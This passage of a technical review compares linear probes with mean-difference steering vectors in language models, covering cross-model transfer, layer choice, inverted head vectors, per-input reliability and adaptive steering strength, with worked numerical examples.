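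A simple calculation accounts for much of this. If only the component of the added vector along Δμ changes the model's behaviour, a direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference is its cosine with Δμ multiplied by the relative strength at which the budget allows it to be added. Directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed them only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength, which was too little to compensate. Across the 14 directions, this prediction correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or more in every combination. It was too low for the intermediate sentiment directions in LLaMA and Qwen, so other components of those vectors must also have contributed.

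In Gemma, a vector that detects a concept poorly can still steer the model. The mean-difference vector had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, little better than guessing, but adding it clearly changed the model's answers. Most of the vector's length seems to lie along noisy directions unrelated to the concept. This noise makes detection unreliable because it varies from text to text, but adding the vector always adds the useful part too.

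#### The gain for sentiment

For sentiment, the best steering direction lay between the mean difference and the probe. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the test reviews and tested the resulting direction on the other half, where it steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction reached the 10% improvement they had required in advance.

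Much of the gain for sentiment came from estimating the directions on different text from the steering prompts. The directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. At λ = τ, the direction then steered only 22 to 54% as strongly as the mean difference, much as in the truthfulness results for LLaMA and Qwen, so the apparent contrast between the two concepts came largely from the set-up.

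Gemma showed the opposite result on truthfulness. In the matched version, which drops an instruction from the prompt, the direction at τ steered better than the mean difference, with a ratio of 1.30, mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. In all six matched combinations, the best direction for steering was still nearer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. This ordering is stable, but the exact best λ depends on the prompts.

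#### Other layers and other budgets

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, with six members of the family instead of 14. The ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The best ranges for probing and steering overlapped in four of the 59 cases, which their rule allowed, and did not overlap in the other 55. The ordering also held, where they could test it, when they rotated the hidden state towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it.

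The choice of side-effect budget mattered little. With a budget a quarter or four times the original size, the strongest steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in every combination.

The layer sweep also shows a gap between detection and control that no choice of λ can close. At layer 28 of LLaMA's 32 layers, the best probe still detected truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.937. Adding the mean difference there moved the answers by only 0.011, compared with 0.455 at layer 10, even though the budget was larger at layer 28. Late layers still contain information about truth, but adding a vector there hardly affects which answer the model prefers.

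### Carrying directions from one model to another

If probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, they should also need different treatment when moved to another model. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with linear maps between the hidden states of their three models, fitting each map on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels.

A steering vector is a change in the hidden state, so the map from model A to model B carries it forwards:

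v in B = M(A→B) v

A probe is a scoring rule. To use A's probe on a hidden state from B, one first has to translate that state back into A's coordinates and then take the dot product with w. This amounts to scoring B's hidden state directly with

w in B = M(B→A)ᵀ w

The two rules match the two ways vectors change when a single model's coordinates change. Here, though, researchers have to estimate the maps, and the translation loses information.

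Testing two concepts on the six ordered pairs of three models gave twelve cases. Probes transferred from one model to another kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean-difference vectors kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own vector. In 11 of the 12 cases, the vector kept a smaller share than the probe did.

This result did not meet the rule that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, although it appears to clearly favor probes. They had defined 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. In nine cases, the steering share fell between those limits, so they classified those cases as inconclusive. They classified one case as sharing only the probe and two as sharing both the probe and steering.

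The percentages aren't fully comparable either, because AUROC flattens out near 1 and so understates losses. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the distance between the two groups' scores shrinks by a third, relative to the spread within each group, its AUROC falls to about 0.88. That still counts as keeping 82% of its performance above chance. Measured by that distance, the carried probes kept only 65 to 79%, and they beat the mean differences in nine of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

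Using the wrong rule to move a direction between models had a much clearer effect. Gemma's mean differences achieved 62 to 81% of the target's own steering effect when moved into LLaMA and Qwen by the steering rule, but only −13 to 7% when moved by the probe rule. Probes moved from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma worked well under the probe rule but failed under the steering rule. With these models, treating a probe and a steering vector as the same kind of vector can make either one useless.

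### Weighing the tests together

The mean difference steered better than a trained or covariance-corrected probe in most of these comparisons, as it did in Zou and colleagues' experiment on utility. The agreement is more convincing because the groups set the steering strength very differently. Li and colleagues used the best strength for each direction, Marks and Tegmark used each probe's own score, Wu and colleagues used a judge's ratings, and Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect equal across directions. The first two methods somewhat favoured the mean difference, but it still steered better when the side effect was equal.

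The size of the mean difference's advantage over the probe is much less certain. It ranges from no advantage to steering more than five times as strongly, depending on the concept, the model and even the wording of the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker tested a third concept by steering models to admit that they don't know an answer, and the probe steered nearly as well as the mean difference in two of the three models.

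The results differ more on detection. The mean difference was as good as a probe in AxBench and much worse in the equal-side-effect study. One likely reason is that correcting for covariance helps only if new texts vary in the same way as the training texts. Marks and Tegmark applied the correction only when they tested on the same kind of statement they had trained on. On other kinds, the uncorrected mean difference generalised about as well as logistic regression in the larger models. Sadeghi and Becker tested their truthfulness probes only on held-out questions from TruthfulQA, so part of the probes' advantage may not carry over to other questions about truth.

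Their study also compares directions within a single family. ReFT-r1 learns its vector from the model's output, and that vector can lie off the path between the detector and the mean difference. Its lead in AxBench suggests that better steering directions exist off that path. Logistic regression can also learn a direction off the path, so the results at λ = τ may not describe every probe that people train in practice.

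None of the four studies compares directions at an equal side effect while having models write long answers. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in probability, which can shift without changing the model's answer. For the third concept, the models wrote only short answers. Sadeghi and Becker always measured the side effect on a single next token, and a direction that looks harmless over one token could still disrupt a long answer. AxBench scored whole replies but let each method use a different steering strength.

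The studies also cover a narrow range of concepts. Three of the four rely on truthfulness, two of them using TruthfulQA, and the concepts in AxBench are mostly tied to particular words. The models are all open and, except for LLaMA-2-70B, have 2 to 13 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run such tests on the hidden states of closed models. In LLaMA-2-70B, logistic regression performed almost as well as the mean difference, so the gap between them could be smaller in large models.

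## When the model does not act on a direction that detects the concept

The covariance of the hidden states explains why the best detector usually points away from the mean difference, but not why adding the mean difference sometimes fails to change the model's behavior. At layer 28 of LLaMA, adding it barely changed the model's answers about truth, although a probe at that layer still detected truthfulness well. Such failures depend on how the later layers process the hidden state.

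Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that research papers often conflate. The claim about representation formation, the step from the input to the hidden state, is that a linear function of the hidden state can recover the concept. The claim about representation use, the step from the hidden state to the output, is that the model relies on this information to produce its answer.

A researcher has to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the set of texts before testing either claim. The model has formed a linear representation of the concept if some w and b predict the labels from h with an average loss below a tolerance chosen in advance. It uses that representation if a specified intervention on h changes the output the way a real change in the concept would.

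A probe tests only whether the model has formed a representation of the concept by the probed layer, not whether later layers use it. Replacing the weights in every later layer with random values would make the model produce nonsense, but it would not change the probe's direction w or its accuracy.

Showing that a model does not use a concept that a probe detects is harder than showing that it does, because an intervention may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong vector, layer or strength.

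### Directions that do not reach the output

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for a way to tell in advance whether steering will work. The method uses the logit lens, a 2020 technique that treats an earlier layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's. Computing the score for a layer takes four steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt with a one-word answer, such as "Japan is located in", and record the hidden state at that layer.
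2. Apply the model's final normalisation step and compare the result with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer.
3. Count the prompt as correct if the right answer, here "Asia", comes out on top.
4. Repeat this for all the prompts about the concept. The share of correct prompts is the layer's score.

The method requires no training. Guessing scores almost zero because Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The prediction for the concept is the highest score at any layer.

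Billa compared these scores with steering results on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations between prompts with the first answer and prompts with the second. Adding it to the activations on prompts with the second answer should raise the probability of the first. The rank correlation between a concept's peak score and its largest gain in probability was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

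The clearest success was continent, which distinguishes Europe from Asia. Its score peaked at 0.70, and steering Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Billa contrasts this with concepts related to parity (even or odd), which had scores below 0.05 and typical gains below 0.01. But the detailed results for Gemma-2-2B don't fit this contrast, because parity scored fairly high in that model and steering still didn't work.

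| Concept in Gemma-2-2B | Peak logit-lens score | Largest gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| loud / quiet | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In this model, low scores reliably predicted small gains, since no concept that scored below 0.1 gained more than 0.024. High scores predicted large gains much less reliably. Among the concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation between score and gain was only 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, though it was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B.

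Steering failed for parity because the difference between the hidden states for even and odd numbers didn't point towards "odd", the word that steering was supposed to produce. The model's output step is roughly linear, so adding a vector d to the hidden state changes each token's score by roughly the score that the token gets from d alone. When Billa scored d alone, the target answer for continent was the third-highest token, but for parity, "odd" ranked somewhere between 13,000th and 16,000th.

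The score also measures something narrower than whether a concept can be steered. It closely follows whether the model answers the prompts correctly, so a low score may only mean that the model wouldn't use that word in that sentence. Sentiment scored 0.131 in Gemma-2-2B and gained just 0.019. Yet Sadeghi and Becker clearly steered sentiment in three other models, where they measured several positive and negative words instead of one.

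### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on three models that accept text, sound and images, using 375 samples that expressed anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness. To find the best layer for reading, they trained probes on sound or images and tested them on text. For steering, they used the mean difference between samples of an emotion and neutral samples, after removing the two directions in which all the samples varied most. A separate classifier then rated the emotion in the generated text.

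In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probes were most accurate at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers (numbered from 0), but steering was most effective at layer 20. The best layers for probing and steering also differed in the other two models, though in one of them the best steering layer came after the best probing layer.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
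| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Adding the joy vector at layer 27 of Qwen raised the rated probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Steering four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues report that steering at the right layers was therefore about 26 times as effective, but this compares four layers with one. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Even that ratio is unstable, because it divides by a number close to zero and comes from only 30 prompts.

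The seven-layer gap also overstates how separate reading and steering are. The probes had already reached 95% of their peak accuracy by layer 20, so a researcher who chose the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would have found the best steering layer. Across all 28 layers, probe accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.45. Wang and colleagues had set two criteria in advance, a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers, and only the gap met its threshold.

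They conclude that steering works best between about half and three-quarters of the way through a model, regardless of where the probe peaks. The evidence is thin because it covers only three models and one kind of concept. In MiniCPM, steering four layers together had no clear effect on joy, so that model's best steering layer may not mean much.

Billa found a similar mismatch with simpler prompts. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", steering Gemma-2-2B at the layer where a trained probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the gap was much smaller, with gains of 0.113 at the probe's most accurate layer and 0.130 at the best layer for steering.

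These probes had an accuracy above 93% at every layer, but accuracy this high doesn't show that a layer is good. The steering target for sequences was "November", which was the answer to only 10 of the 433 prompts. If the probes had to separate that answer from the rest, as seems likely, always choosing "not November" would have been right 97.7% of the time. AUROC would have been a better measure.

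The two studies differ on which layers to use instead. Steering worked on Billa's prompts only in late layers, where the answer was already readable with the logit lens. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the word for the emotion typically entered the lens's top 50 tokens only at layer 23, after the best steering layer. Someone following Billa's rule would therefore have avoided the layers that worked.

The results probably differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Billa measured the probability of a single next word, which adding a vector at a late layer can raise directly. Wang and colleagues rated texts of up to 80 tokens, and a joyful text doesn't need to contain the word "joy". Adding the vector at a middle layer leaves several layers to turn the emotion into suitable words.

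### Vectors with the opposite effect

A vector can also detect a concept well but suppress it when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads and called them inverted steering vectors. These vectors suppress the concept on average over many prompts, unlike a vector that usually induces the concept but suppresses it on some inputs.

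The researchers studied Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, with five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and corrigibility (accepting correction). For each head that detected a concept well, they added the head's mean difference at more than 40 positive and negative strengths and scored the model's multiple-choice answers. They discarded strengths that made the answers unusable. In one Qwen head, the mean difference detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often as the strength increased.

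This is consistent with the theorem that adding Δμ raises every linear readout that predicts the labels, because the theorem concerns the complete hidden state and a head's output is only one part of that sum. Suppose the model's readout is 3 points higher for texts with the concept, because the other parts of the hidden state add 4 and this head subtracts 1. The head's output still differs between the two groups of texts, so a probe can use it to detect the concept, but adding more of that difference lowers the readout.

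Some heads may counteract a concept when it is present, much as an air conditioner counteracts heat. A running air conditioner is a good indicator of hot weather, but switching it on cools the room. Torop and colleagues didn't test whether heads do this.

They did develop a test that identifies inverted vectors without generating any text:

1. Give the model questions related to the concept, without answers.
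2. Add the vector to its own head at a range of positive and negative strengths.
3. At the last token of each question, take a reading from every later head that detects the concept well. The reading is the dot product of the head's output with that head's own mean difference.
4. Divide the average change in each reading by the reading's normal standard deviation across questions, and compute how fast the result rises or falls with the strength.
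5. Average these slopes over the later heads.

If a later head's readings have a standard deviation of 2, and adding the vector at strength 5 lowers them by 1 on average, the change is −0.5 standard deviations and the slope is −0.1 per unit of strength. If the average slope across the later heads is negative, adding the vector lowers their readings on average, as if the concept had become weaker, so the vector is probably inverted.

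Torop and colleagues tried the test on 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91, and classifying the vectors by the sign of the average was 81% accurate. The AUROC rose to 0.99 for the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects. These numbers don't show how common inversion is, because the 45 inverted vectors were the three strongest for each combination of model and concept.

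The effect of correcting the signs is a better guide to its practical importance. They used the method of Li and colleagues, which steers the heads that detect a concept best, but reversed the vector for every head with a negative average. They ran 30 experiments, promoting and suppressing each of five concepts in three models. Reversing the vectors improved the result in 27 of them, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

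Truthfulness in Gemma shows what was going wrong. Another language model rated the unsteered answers at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Aim | Without sign flips | With sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| Promote truthfulness | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Suppress truthfulness | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Without the flips, trying to suppress truthfulness increased it slightly. When the aim was to promote truthfulness, the best strength found in the search was only 0.25, compared with 8 after the flips. Pushing harder in the original directions apparently didn't help, as one would expect if some heads counteracted others.

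### Information that the model does not express

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) studied information that probes could decode but hardly appeared in the models' answers. They gave eight language models engineering sketches, written as lists of shapes and coordinates. One task was to identify the relation between two shapes, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. The other was to determine whether a whole sketch had too few constraints, too many or the right number.

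Two controls provide baselines for the probes. A probe trained on shuffled labels shows how well the classifier can do when there is nothing to learn. A probe on a model with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture alone. Alain and Bengio had already found this to be a concern for images of digits. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight.

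| Measurement | Relation between two shapes | Constraint status of a sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Probe on the trained model | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| Advantage over the random model | 0.174–0.220 | 0.041–0.051 |
| The model's own answers | 0.028–0.344 | – |

Probes for the relation between shapes passed both controls. They scored about as well as guessing with shuffled labels, and clearly better on the trained models than on untrained models with random weights. For constraint status, probes on the random models scored 0.676 to 0.690, so training the models added little to the score. Judging by the probe scores alone, one would have concluded that the models represented constraint status better than the relations.

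When Liang and colleagues asked the models to name the relation, the models scored far below the probes. They then tried to steer the answers with mean differences, for example from "no constraint" to "parallel". They tested five strengths at an early layer and at the layer where the probe worked best, with ten random directions for comparison. The steering did not reliably control the answers.

The comparison between probes and answers is not quite fair, however, because the probes learned from thousands of labelled pairs, while the models received no examples and had to complete an unfamiliar line of code. A model might represent a relation without connecting it to the label the researchers intended. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on only 400 labelled pairs, and the answers of all three improved substantially, which supports this reading.

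So the information may still have been useful to the models, even though they failed to express it in this format. Adding a vector along the mean difference did not correct this failure, but the steering test covered only two label changes in three models. It also used the same absolute strengths throughout, which may have been too weak in models whose hidden states have large norms.

Liang and colleagues also damaged the hidden states for one of the shapes and then restored them at a later layer. This often restored the probe's original prediction. But they measured the probe's prediction, not the model's answer, so the result is still little evidence about whether the model uses what the probe detects.

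### Probes restricted to influential directions

If a probe fails at steering because it relies on directions that the later layers ignore, one remedy is to keep those directions out of the probe. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, started from a formula for the effect of a small push. They chose a set of words that express a concept and considered how their total probability changes when the hidden state moves along v:

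change per unit of push ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- Capacity measures how strongly the push changes the scores of the possible next tokens, whichever tokens they are. It is the standard deviation of those changes, with each token weighted by its current probability.
- Responsiveness measures how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the concept's words have a total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)).
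- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in score and membership of the concept's set of words. It can be negative, in which case the push suppresses the concept.

Suppose the capacity is 2 and the alignment is 0.4. If the concept's words have a probability of 50%, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the product of all three is 0.4, so a small push of length 0.1 adds about 4 percentage points. If the words have a probability of 0.1%, the responsiveness is about 0.03, and the same push adds about a quarter of a percentage point.

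The formula is exact only for very small pushes, but it also helped explain larger ones. Across 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. While the text remained fluent, steering mostly raised the probability of words that were already likely in context. About 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were among the likeliest 2.5% before steering.

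Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the space. In the typical context, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes of the same length. This is another reason, besides the covariance of the hidden states, why mean differences tend to steer better.

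Shafran and Geva therefore trained what they call causal probes, which can use only directions with high capacity. These probes improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

The earlier example with two numbers, where the best detector used the second number to cancel noise in the first, shows why a causal probe can be less accurate. If the later layers don't use the second number, a causal probe can't use it either and has to point along Δμ. Its whole length then lies along the number that affects the output, but its AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.76. The loss is much smaller in real models, which suggests that most of the information a probe needs is in directions that also influence the output.

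The restriction removes directions that do nothing, but a direction can have high capacity and still change the wrong words. The influential directions also differ from one context to the next, so no fixed probe can match all of them. The improvement is measured against ordinary probes, which often steer very poorly. In AxBench, even a gain of 118% would leave the linear probe scoring slightly below the mean difference.

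### What to check before steering with a probe

Most of these failures are cheap to detect before anyone relies on a probe direction for steering.

1. Retrain the probe with shuffled labels and on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy does nearly as well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model learned the concept.
2. For a target that is a single word, compute the logit-lens score. Billa expects negligible effects if it stays below 0.05 at every layer and considers steering promising above 0.1, though larger models may need different thresholds. It is also worth checking which tokens the steering vector itself favours, and whether the target word is already so likely that its probability can hardly rise.
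3. Choose the layer by steering at several layers on a small set of prompts, and measure the outcome that matters in practice. A layer that is good for producing one word may be poor for changing the tone of a paragraph.
4. Try both signs. For one concept in Gemma, the test with later heads took about 3 seconds per strength, while generating answers took nearly 3 minutes. But the test misclassified about a fifth of the vectors, so its verdict needs confirmation from generated text.
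5. Add random vectors of the same length. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, only this comparison showed that the small gain in joy had nothing to do with the joy vector.
6. Compare the probe direction with the mean difference at an equal side effect. If the mean difference steers better, the probe can still monitor the concept while the mean difference does the steering.

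## When one fixed push fails, and setting the push from the reading

A steering vector can strengthen a concept on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Activation addition moves every hidden state by the same αv, whether the text needs a large change or already expresses the concept. If the later layers read the concept linearly, adding αv would change that reading by the same amount in every context, but measurements on individual inputs show that the effect varies.

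### Effects that differ from input to input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's traits, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, they averaged the difference between the hidden state at the answer that fits the trait and the hidden state at the other answer. They added the resulting vector at the last token of new questions from the same dataset.

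They tested the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they took the model's score for the answer that fits the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to these differences across the seven strengths. The slope measures how well the vector works. If the difference rises steadily from −1 at the lowest strength to 5 at the highest, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the model less likely to show the trait.

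In every dataset, the slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. These vectors can fail this way on particular questions even when they work on average, unlike the inverted vectors of Torop and colleagues, which suppress a concept on average.

A share near one half could also come from a vector with no real effect, since its slopes would be small and about as often negative as positive. But in some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which random scatter around zero would not produce.

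Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer was "A" and which was "B" so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a letter. Still, in one dataset about accepting new goals, steering worked better when the answer that fits the trait was "B", and in one about self-awareness it worked better when that answer was "A". Randomising keeps the letter out of the vector, but the later layers apparently still respond to the same vector differently depending on the letter. This effect explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

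Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by adding "You believe you are being watched by humans", and steered with the vectors from the original prompts. Slopes on the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though steering was weaker on average after the change. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, which is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

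Tan and colleagues point out that success on similar prompts is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance. Their tests don't show how often a fixed direction fails in ordinary use, since a shift in the scores for "A" and "B" may not change the chosen answer, let alone a written reply.

### Predicting an unreliable vector from its training pairs

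Datasets that were hard to steer in Llama were mostly hard to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77), so it makes sense to look for the cause in the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) did this for 36 of these trait datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found two properties of the training pairs that predict how well a vector works.

One is agreement between the pairs. Each pair gives a difference dᵢ between two hidden states, and the steering vector Δμ is the average of these differences. If θᵢ is the angle between dᵢ and Δμ, then

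‖Δμ‖ = average of ‖dᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

If every difference has length 10 and their average cosine with the steering vector is 0.3, the steering vector has length 3, because the rest cancels out in the averaging. Datasets with a higher average cosine had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In the six least steerable datasets, some differences were at right angles to the steering vector.

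Disagreement also makes the vector shorter. Braun normally added each vector at strength 1, so a dataset with poor agreement got a weaker push. The weaker push could partly explain the smaller effects, but it doesn't readily explain why the effect reversed on more inputs.

The other property is how well the two groups of hidden states separate along Δμ. Braun measured this with d′, the distance between the groups' average scores divided by their typical standard deviation. If the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives d′ = 4 and a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1. For normal distributions, the corresponding AUROCs are 0.998 and 0.76. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer reversed inputs.

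So a vector that detects the concept well is more likely to steer reliably, at least across datasets within one model. But Sadeghi and Becker's mean differences steered Gemma despite detecting the concepts poorly, so good detection isn't necessary.

More data would not have helped much. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Braun also tried seven prompt formats with different combinations of instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly.

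Braun concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple to approximate how the model represents many of these behaviours. The evidence is a set of correlations in one model, so it supports this explanation without proving it. Both properties describe a whole dataset, so a researcher can use them to spot a vector that may be unreliable, but not to predict which new inputs will reverse its effect.

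### What too strong a push does

A larger α may move inputs that barely respond, but in earlier tests reviewed by Braun, large strengths made freely written text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. One hypothesis is that the push takes the hidden state outside the region that ordinary text produces, so the later layers process states unlike any that occurred in training. A larger push along an imperfect direction also disturbs unrelated concepts more. In a long reply these changes can accumulate, because the method adds the vector at successive tokens and attention carries the altered states forward.

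*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) limits the push so that the hidden state stays within the range the model produces when it shows the desired behaviour on its own.

1. Collect prompts on which the model naturally shows the behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't. Record the hidden state at the last token of each, and use the mean difference as the steering vector.
2. Reduce the hidden states with PCA to the few directions that hold about 40% of their variance.
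3. For the prompts with the behaviour, measure how far each reduced state lies from the group's average, relative to the group's normal variation in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Set a limit ε that 95% of them satisfy.
4. At each token, choose the largest α that keeps the steered state within ε. The squared distance is a quadratic function of α, so the quadratic formula gives the answer directly. If no α reaches the region, choose the one that comes closest.
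5. Steer only at layers where the vector also classifies the original prompts well, with an F1 score above 0.7.

Suppose the reduced state has two numbers, the reduced steering vector is (1, 0), and the limit is 2. Suppose also that the group with the behaviour is centred on (4, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction.

| Reduced state before steering | Chosen α | Reduced state after steering |
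|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | (6, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) |
| (7, 0) | −1 | (6, 0) |
| (0, 3) | 4 | (4, 3) |

The third state had already gone too far, so the formula pulls it back. The fourth can't reach the region by moving along this vector, so it stops at the nearest point it can reach. In the other cases, the method moves the state to the far edge of the region, even if the state starts at the centre, where the behaviour is already typical.

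### The smallest push that reaches a target

A reading can be used to push as far as the limit allows, or to push only when the reading is too low and only as far as needed. The second method uses more of the reading than Zou and colleagues' sign-dependent operation, which uses only its sign.

Suppose a probe scores a hidden state by w·h + b, and the researcher wants the score to reach a target t. A shift δ has to satisfy

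w·(h + δ) + b = t, so w·δ = t − b − w·h

The right-hand side is the gap between the target and the current score. The shortest δ that closes the gap has to point along w (or directly against it, if the score is too high), because any part of δ at right angles to w would add length without changing the score. Writing δ as a multiple of w and solving for that multiple gives

δ = ((t − b − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

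Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0, h = (1, 0) and t = 13. The score is 3, so the gap is 10. The squared length of w is 25, so the shift is 10/25 = 0.4 times w, or (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. The new hidden state is (2.2, 1.6), and its score is 6.6 + 6.4 = 13. A hidden state of (3, 0) starts with a score of 9 and needs a shift of length 0.8. A hidden state of (3, 2) already scores 17, so a rule that only corrects low scores does not change it.

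The result guarantees only that the probe's score reaches t. The smallest push runs along the probe, and the probe is often a worse steering direction than the mean difference. A researcher can keep the probe for the reading and push along Δμ instead, with strength

α = (t − b − w·h) / (w·Δμ)

as long as w·Δμ is positive. If Δμ = (2, 0) in the example, then w·Δμ = 6 and α is about 1.67. The shift is (3.33, 0), and the score again reaches 13. This push is longer than the minimum by a factor of one over the cosine between w and Δμ, here 1/0.6. With the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker measured near their best probes, the push along Δμ would have to be about two to four times as long.

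However, which push is smallest depends on how one measures length. In ordinary Euclidean length, the smallest push that closes the gap runs along the probe w. The in-distribution method measures distance relative to normal variation. If one does the same here, using the within-class covariance Σ_W, the smallest push is proportional to Σ_W w. For the best linear detector, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, so this push runs along Δμ.

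### Setting the strength at every token

Sadeghi and Becker describe two methods, LiSeCo (by Cheng and Amo Alonso) and MERA (by Hedström and colleagues), that steer along a probe's direction and use a formula to set the strength for each token. Cheng and Amo Alonso note that being able to read a concept linearly doesn't always mean you can control it linearly. MERA's probe predicts the model's error. When the prediction passes a calibrated threshold, MERA applies a push that grows with the predicted error, and otherwise it does nothing. Vogels and colleagues report that MERA improved accuracy more than a fixed push did in its original tests.

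They compared their own method with MERA's formula, which in their version is

α = max(0, (t − v·h) / ‖v‖²)

This is the smallest push from the previous section, with b = 0 and no push once the score reaches t. But they replaced the probe with the mean difference, so they read and steered with the same vector. They also calibrated t on a single dataset of spam messages, and that threshold may not suit the other datasets.

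They scored each method by the share of the model's failures that steering corrected. Raising the success rate from 40% to 70%, for example, corrects half of the failures and scores 0.5. A negative score is the share of successes lost. The table gives averages over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The first column covers six datasets with one-token answers, and the others cover written answers on hallucination and myopia.

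| Method | One-token answers | Written, hallucination | Written, myopia | Perplexity of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push, strength 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Fixed push, strength 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| MERA's formula | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 4.2 |
| In-distribution steering | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 4.2 |

Both adaptive methods corrected far more failures than the fixed pushes, with only slightly higher perplexity. They did about equally well on the written answers. Vogels and colleagues' own method has a clearer lead in their overall averages, because those averages include another set of prompts on which MERA's formula often pushed too hard and reduced the text to repeated fragments.

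The comparison with fixed steering is less convincing, because the adaptive methods also pushed harder. In Gemma-2-2B, the strength of in-distribution steering, averaged over all layers and tokens, was 0.21 on hallucination and 0.33 on myopia, compared with 0.08 for the fixed push at strength 1. Vogels and colleagues did not test fixed strengths above 1.5, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from adapting the push and how much from pushing harder.

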